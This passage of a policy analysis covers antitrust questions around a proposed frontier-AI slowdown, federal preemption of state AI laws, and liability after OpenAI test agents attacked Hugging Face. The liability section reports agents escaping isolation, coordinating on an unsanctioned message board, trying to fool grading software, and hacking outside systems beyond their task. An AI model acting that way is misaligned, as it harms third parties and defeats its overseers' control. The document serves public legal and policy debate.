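A cartel usually wants to restrict or exclude smaller rivals, because they can take its customers, so it would be useful to know which companies the agreement restricts. In an August post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models and leave companies that are catching up unrestricted. If a later version also restricted those companies, the cartel explanation would become more likely. But the freedom to catch up is weak evidence against a cartel if the leaders are so far ahead that nobody could catch up in time.

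A safety agreement should also name the danger that justifies the slowdown, a test for it and a result that lets work resume, whereas a cartel has no reason to stop while it remains profitable. The developers' account would be more credible if they moved researchers and computing to safety work, and much less credible if prices rose while safety budgets stayed flat. They also have no good safety reason to discuss prices or customers with one another.

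Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that evaluators with such ties can still find fault with a developer, but an evaluator would find it hard to criticize a client paying it $1 billion.

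Anthropic's motive is weaker evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve its lead, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the terms. But a slowdown by the leader would also do the most good, so any worthwhile proposal would raise the same suspicion.

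### What enforcers and rivals said

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to the combination of requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. New rules could keep small companies out of the market, and the exemption could then let the large companies already in it stop competing. The Indian Express reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His worry is reasonable, but it applies much less to rules that exempt small developers, as Anthropic's proposals do.

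Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued that if AI is as consequential as its developers believe, the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Federal officials could partly meet this objection by sitting in on the talks and publishing what the companies agreed. Amodei preferred that the government mediate, but he was willing to do without it. Gomez's objection applies most strongly to talks without government mediation.

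Two enforcers from the Biden administration thought the exemption unnecessary. Lina Khan again answered that existing law already covers AI companies. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". He added that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. This is true of many products, but it leaves out the problem in the game, where each company could choose safety but would lose by doing so.

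OpenAI also saw no need for a waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without one. According to Asianet Newsable, those talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different things.

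### What existing guidance covers

Several antitrust experts pointed to an April 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. For example, a bank that discovers a new virus can send its competitors the virus's technical signature and a way to block it. The statement covers this kind of technical information, which is very different from information about prices, output, costs or business plans.

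Much AI safety work resembles this. If Anthropic found a phrase that made chatbots explain how to culture a pathogen, it could probably warn OpenAI and describe a fix. Developers could probably also share incident reports and test models together, if they took some care over what else they revealed.

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan in writing before acting, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers advisory opinions for a similar purpose. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

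These letters state only what the agency intends to do. A court may find the agency's view persuasive, but private plaintiffs and states can still sue. An agency also can't create a new exemption from a statute, so without Congress the government could issue Amodei's "waiver" only as a promise not to sue. Companies have also lacked general guidance since the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

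According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may jointly limit the pace of development, their output, their models' capabilities or the timing of releases. Such limits are central to Amodei's second step.

Felstead shows how the risk varies with the design, using a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but companies have little assurance that others will pause. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who then orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still stops another company's product. A formal agreement among the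 developers carries the most legal risk. Its commitments, checks and penalties, like the 2-point fine in the game, would make developers keep to the pause, but a plaintiff could also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

### Where the request stands

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, named in the suit as SpaceXAI, in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on public statements, treating the essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence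 that the companies knew the legal risk.

The suit looks fairly weak on those facts. Praising an essay isn't obviously a commitment to do anything, and OpenAI had released another model by November. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask the government for an exemption. The suit could still discourage cooperation, because companies' lawyers will now worry about what their chief executives say in public when a rival announces a delay. The signatories of the White House accord, who promised to meet regularly on common standards, have the same reason to be careful.

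The companies continued to seek an exemption. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This would go considerably further than a narrow waiver for conversations between companies, though it may be closer to what a slowdown would need.

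The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance. Most of the antitrust experts asked in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance or review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives and that the government should regulate them in advance.

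By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the agencies appeared to have granted what Amodei asked for. A full exemption and a safety law both need an act of Congress, which makes the exemption rather unattractive. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at a specified level of danger, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In the essay, Amodei called regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective way to set the pace, and followed up in November with an outline for such a law.

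## The attempt to override state AI laws

The campaign to override state AI laws could release developers from many statutes at once, while an antitrust waiver would release them from one federal statute. The campaign has also had much stronger backing, including President Trump's, but it has mostly failed. By early December 2026, Congress had passed nothing that overrides state AI laws, and a sponsor of the leading bill was rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws.

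### When preemption works as an exemption

Congress sometimes specifies which state laws it is preempting, while in other cases a court infers a conflict between state and federal law. Companies usually have a federal rule to follow in place of the preempted state laws. For example, airlines answer to the FAA for the safety of their aircraft rather than to fifty state regulators, and few people consider this an exemption from regulation.

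Congress can in effect exempt developers by removing a state rule without replacing it. Suppose a state requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, and Congress then bars states from regulating AI but passes no reporting rule of its own. Developers would no longer have to report a theft, even though no law explicitly exempts them. General laws on fraud and negligence would still apply, so the exemption would cover only rules written specifically for AI.

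### What the states require

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including the risks they assessed, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

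New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also requires large developers to file ownership details with the state. Illinois's SB 315 resembles New York's law and adds independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

These duties are fairly light. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk's xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. Bullock thinks the state has no realistic way to demand more.

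Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, but it never took effect in that form. xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, because industry lobbyists were also pressing Colorado's legislators, and Polis had doubts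 about the original law when he signed it.

### The moratorium, and pressure from the White House

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. Bullock says it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", so of the proposals in this dispute, it came closest to a full exemption.

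Supporters of the moratorium tried cutting it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, has since called it a "messaging amendment". In MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, he says he was "flabbergasted" that it passed the House. He says he wanted the federal government to go first and define which parts of AI regulation belonged to the states.

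House Republicans failed again in December 2025, when they tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. Semafor's *Debatable* quotes one Republican objector, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who wanted a national standard that states could exceed.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order put pressure on states instead. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme. It also called for a federal statute to override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited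 Exceptions*.

Federal pressure can stop a state AI bill even without legal power to override it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

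The White House published its proposal for a statute on 20 March 2026. This framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". It would also give developers a liability shield by barring states from penalising them when other people use their models to break the law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that states could still enforce general child-protection laws. The framework came close to repeating the moratorium because the White House also asked Congress not to create a new regulator.

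On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Trump's order had asked the commission to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's original act, which the state had already replaced by the time of the vote, would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives only the agency's opinion. A court would have to decide whether it was right, and none had by late November.

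### Waivers of federal rules: the SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, concerns federal rules rather than state laws. A company that develops or uses AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify an agency's rule. The company would first have to describe the risks and how it would limit them. The agency would judge the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

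The case for such trials is reasonable, because agencies wrote many of their rules assuming a person would do the work, and a limited trial could show whether a rule still protects anybody. But ten years is long for a trial, and the final decision would move from an agency that knows the subject to an office that answers directly to the president.

The act would matter most to companies that use AI in medicine, banking or transport, where many federal rules could be waived. Frontier developers face few federal rules on training models, so they would gain little at present. That could change if Congress told an agency to write such rules, because the new rules might also qualify for waivers. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

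### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, the first serious proposal to replace state laws instead of just removing them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The companies' duties and the limit on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

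Bullock called this the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Courts often decide whether federal law displaces a state law by looking at the state law's effects, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because in practice the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law on how chatbots talk to children might be void if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

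Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the freeze, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

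### The FRONTIER Act

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills, partly because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. The safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides companies into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

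- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A *large frontier developer* has also, over the previous three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an external auditor every year to check that it did. It must also send Commerce regular summaries of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models.
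- A *very large frontier developer* has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess, at least every six months, whether its precautions are good enough.

The six-monthly assessment goes well beyond Responsible Care's audits of procedures. But the standard is awkward, because precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic, which is only partly a technical judgment.

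Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Commerce Secretary may suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Defying such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who defies it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

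The bill is much weaker between those extremes. If an assessor finds a developer's precautions inadequate, the developer must explain in writing what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor's reply goes to Commerce. But unless the danger is imminent, no provision clearly requires the developer to follow the assessor's advice. Bullock found much the same gap in the June draft.

The bill also gives licensed assessors a liability shield. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an assessor only over a death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them, so some protection makes sense. But this shield would also cover careless assessors, whose main penalty would be losing their licence.

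#### What the states would lose

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. States would keep their general laws, child-protection laws and rules for businesses that use AI.

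This is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress removes state rules only on subjects where it supplies federal ones. Most of the objections to the June draft are therefore much weaker here. Some gaps remain, and in those preemption would again work as an exemption.

The bill could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. It sets no starting date for the ban on state rules, so the ban would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Unless a court read the word "new" as sparing laws already in force, no law would require a developer to have a framework for most of that year. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

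The bill also leaves a gap for companies with little revenue. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would not count as "large", because a company must meet both financial tests to qualify. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit, and no state could require either. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if new methods let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing.

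The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it would last until Congress repealed it.

### Three days or fifteen

Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within 3 days, and a new federal law allows 15. On 1 June a developer discovers that someone has stolen the weights of its best model.

If the federal law is a ceiling, the state deadline is void and the developer has until 16 June to tell the federal agency about the theft. If the thief uses the model to attack a hospital on 9 June, the developer may not yet have told any government, and it would not have broken the law by waiting.

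If the federal law is a floor, the state deadline still applies, so the developer must tell the state by 4 June and the federal agency by 16 June. It can obey both laws. In practice it would probably send the same report to both on 4 June, so the strictest state's deadline would in effect apply nationwide.

If Congress had voided the state rule and passed nothing, as the moratorium would have done, no report would ever be due.

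The kind of preemption matters only when the state law is stricter than the federal one. If the federal deadline were 3 days and the state deadline 15, the developer would have to report to the federal agency within 3 days under either kind.

The actual deadlines are close to these. The June draft gave developers 15 days, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. As a limit on how strict states could be, the draft would have given developers 12 more days than New York does. The FRONTIER Act adopted the 72-hour deadline.

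A floor is harder to apply when the laws differ in more than one way. Suppose the state's 3-day rule applies only after somebody has been hurt, while the federal 15-day rule also covers thefts and near misses. Neither law is plainly more protective. A court could compare them clause by clause and keep the stricter part of each, or compare them as a whole and keep only one. Companies would want to know which approach applies before they had an incident to report.

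### How bad is the patchwork?

The main argument for a ceiling is that fifty sets of rules cost too much to follow. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, told Semafor that about 1,200 state AI proposals and laws made compliance "virtually impossible" for start-ups. Most of those were proposals, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

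The same association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption by companies. That leaves about $39 billion for everything else. The $600 billion estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the association's assumptions, and it provides very little information about what companies now spend on complying with state laws.

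The state laws that apply to frontier developers overlap heavily. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, and the federal bills borrow from them.

| | Incident report due within | Outside audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a later violation |
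| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for a later violation |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | 15 days | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the largest developers | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, otherwise $1 million |

A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, pays for one audit and publishes one careful framework meets most of the requirements in all three states. A developer with at least $500 million in revenue can afford the extra paperwork, and start-ups are exempt from the heaviest duties.

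The complaint has more merit for other kinds of AI law. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, gave Keith the example of online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it can use to do so. A small firm that sells hiring software in thirty states may also face thirty definitions of a risky system. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws alone, even though their differences cost small companies the most. It would instead impose uniformity on frontier safety laws, where the states already largely agree.

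The patchwork of state laws may get worse. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, warned that the longer Congress waits, the harder preemption becomes, because states keep adopting different laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). That is a fair argument for passing a federal law soon, but it doesn't show that the law should stop states from setting stricter rules.

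### States as testing grounds, and as a safeguard

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which try out different rules so that Congress can copy the ones that work. This has already happened on frontier safety, where Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated California's law almost word for word. Illinois will test whether audits work when the developer picks and pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least trouble to their clients, and if he is right, Congress can avoid repeating the mistake nationally. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing auditors instead.

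States are also a safeguard against regulatory capture in Washington. Under a federal ceiling, an industry that won over one federal department would face no other regulator. This is a plausible worry, because the Commerce Department would run the system and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by letting state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal rules. But Commerce would write those rules, and the US attorney general could put a state's suit on hold by filing one over the same violations, even if the federal case were weak.

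State governments are open to pressure too, as Colorado and Utah found, but the public is still protected because a company has to win in many capitals instead of one. States are willing to act, as California showed in November when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

Supporters of federal law have two better arguments than the one about a patchwork of state laws. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more expertise and money for complex regulation than any state, and is the only body that can realistically be trusted with high-stakes national security work. He wants it to start building that capacity now, because it couldn't do so in a few months once a crisis came. The second argument is that if every developer follows California's rules everywhere, Californians are in effect legislating for people in Ohio who can't vote in California. A federal floor would fully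 address the first concern but only partly address the second, since Ohioans would still live with whatever California added.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which large states would pass closely matching laws on frontier AI that would act as a national standard until Congress adopted one. California, New York and Illinois have already partly done this. The approach suits OpenAI fairly well, because one compliance programme would cover every state that joined. It would also give the public some protection while Congress debates. The risk is that opponents could cite the need for matching laws against any state that wants to go further. The first few laws would then become an informal upper limit that no legislature had voted for.

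Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. Dario Amodei argued then that Congress should first create a federal transparency standard, which could then replace state laws. By November 2026 he was asking for more, a federal law that would mainly set a minimum standard and would not protect compliant companies from lawsuits. The most important of these conditions is the order of events, because a developer that wants state laws removed before federal rules exist is asking for an exemption, while one that accepts preemption only after a federal rule is in force is asking for uniform regulation.

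### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections made a federal ceiling much less likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats have since elected caucus chair, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) adds that he is drafting a testing and audit bill that would set a floor.

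On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The bill would now override only state laws less protective than its own provisions. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. By the end of the month, Trahan had not published the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without him.

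Even if every Democrat supported a floor, she would still need at least four Republicans in the Senate, where a bill normally needs 60 votes. Lummis's comments suggest that some might support it. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and a floor isn't the single standard he has demanded. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Since the elections, the industry has less to offer in such a compromise.

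The states are likely to act before the federal government. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's president, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia's bill died in the Utah Senate, and he plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, when he will be a senator.

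## Liability for harm: the Hugging Face break-in and California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under laws that don't mention AI, including a public nuisance law from 1872. The case is therefore a good test of the claim by Lina Khan and others that AI developers are already subject to the law and need no special regime.

### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but hundreds gained internet access and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

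OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had a test that its designers had mistakenly made impossible to pass honestly, and they looked for ways to fool the grading software. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

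The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot". In August it published a technical report and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

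### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and the company it oversees. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight while it was removing safeguards from the models it tested and missing signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that the potential harm to all internet users outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public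 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into software repositories and foreign government databases, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Bonta's press release called these "at least 80 cyber incidents", which overstates them, because many may never have reached a computer outside OpenAI.

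California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance and give up any profits from those practices. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, it would be $400,000. If each of a million misled customers counted, it would be $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the money, since a judge could in effect write OpenAI's testing rules.

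#### Was the attack foreseeable?

OpenAI called the break-in unprecedented, but Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively to finish a task. He says the company nevertheless removed the models' safeguards, put them in a test environment with exploitable flaws, and overlooked weeks of evidence that agents were getting out.

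Both descriptions could be accurate. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the details. A developer could foresee that a model built to hack, with its safeguards off, might hack somebody, even if it didn't foresee the use of a message board. The allegation about missed warnings looks like the strongest part of the case, if the state can prove it.

OpenAI says the suit seems to target it alone for a problem that all the leading developers have found. It points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI is right that others have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone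 Rogue*, 2026).

But showing that a failing is common has long been a poor defence in American courts. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

No court has yet ruled on any of California's allegations.

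### Federal law on hacking

If a person had done what the agents did, federal prosecutors would have an obvious charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law requires intent, and apparently nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have brought a case over the break-in.

British law may have the same gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* questions whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system is an offence in Britain. Hacking laws assume a hacker with a state of mind, but the only possible hackers in this case were programs. The claim that existing law already covers AI is therefore too strong on this point.

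### Negligence, step by step

Lawyers expect most private suits over rogue agents to be for negligence, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). An agent can't be negligent itself, because the law imposes duties on persons, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains. If 700 employees had attacked Hugging Face as part of their jobs, OpenAI could have been liable for the attack even if it wasn't at fault itself. Since the attackers were software, a plaintiff has to show that people at OpenAI were careless. If Hugging Face sued, it would have to prove four things.

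1. **Duty.** OpenAI owed Hugging Face reasonable care. Someone who tests a dangerous thing generally owes care to the strangers it could foreseeably hurt, so this step is probably the easiest.
2. **Breach.** OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would. The court would look at what the agents could reach, who was watching them, and how quickly anyone responded. OpenAI's admission about monitoring would help Hugging Face here.
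3. **Cause.** Proper care would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could answer that the agents would have slipped past better monitoring too, or that they got in partly through a weakness in Hugging Face's own servers.
4. **Damage.** Hugging Face lost something the law compensates. The cost of investigating and repairing its systems might qualify.

The last step would block claims by many other victims of a cyberattack. Courts often refuse compensation for financial losses when the plaintiff suffered no injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover their lost income. A shop that closed for a week because an agent had disabled its payment provider might also be unable to recover its losses.

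California avoided most of these problems by pleading neither negligence nor product liability. It can win penalties for deception without showing that anyone suffered a loss. It also didn't bring a separate claim under SB 53, its law on frontier AI.

OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A California statute, AB 316, has barred that defence since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. Defendants can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

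### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning.

A plaintiff suing over an AI agent might argue that a safer design was available, such as one that asks permission before using a password it has found, or that the developer failed to warn customers that the agent sometimes ignores limits. Private plaintiffs usually plead both theories alongside negligence, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Florida made much the same claims in its June suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

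Applying product liability to AI raises two difficulties. American courts have traditionally not treated software as a product, although that is changing. Product liability also covers things that a company puts on the market, but at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal experiment. The doctrine fits a faulty agent sold to a hospital much better than a model that escapes from a laboratory, and some of the accidents that developers fear most would happen before release.

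Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes to fill this gap with an older rule about unusually dangerous activities. A company that demolishes a building with explosives pays for the neighbours' broken windows even if it took every precaution. If courts treated tests of advanced AI in the same way, Hugging Face would still have to prove that the test caused it damage, but it wouldn't have to argue about what a reasonable developer does.

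### What is hard to prove

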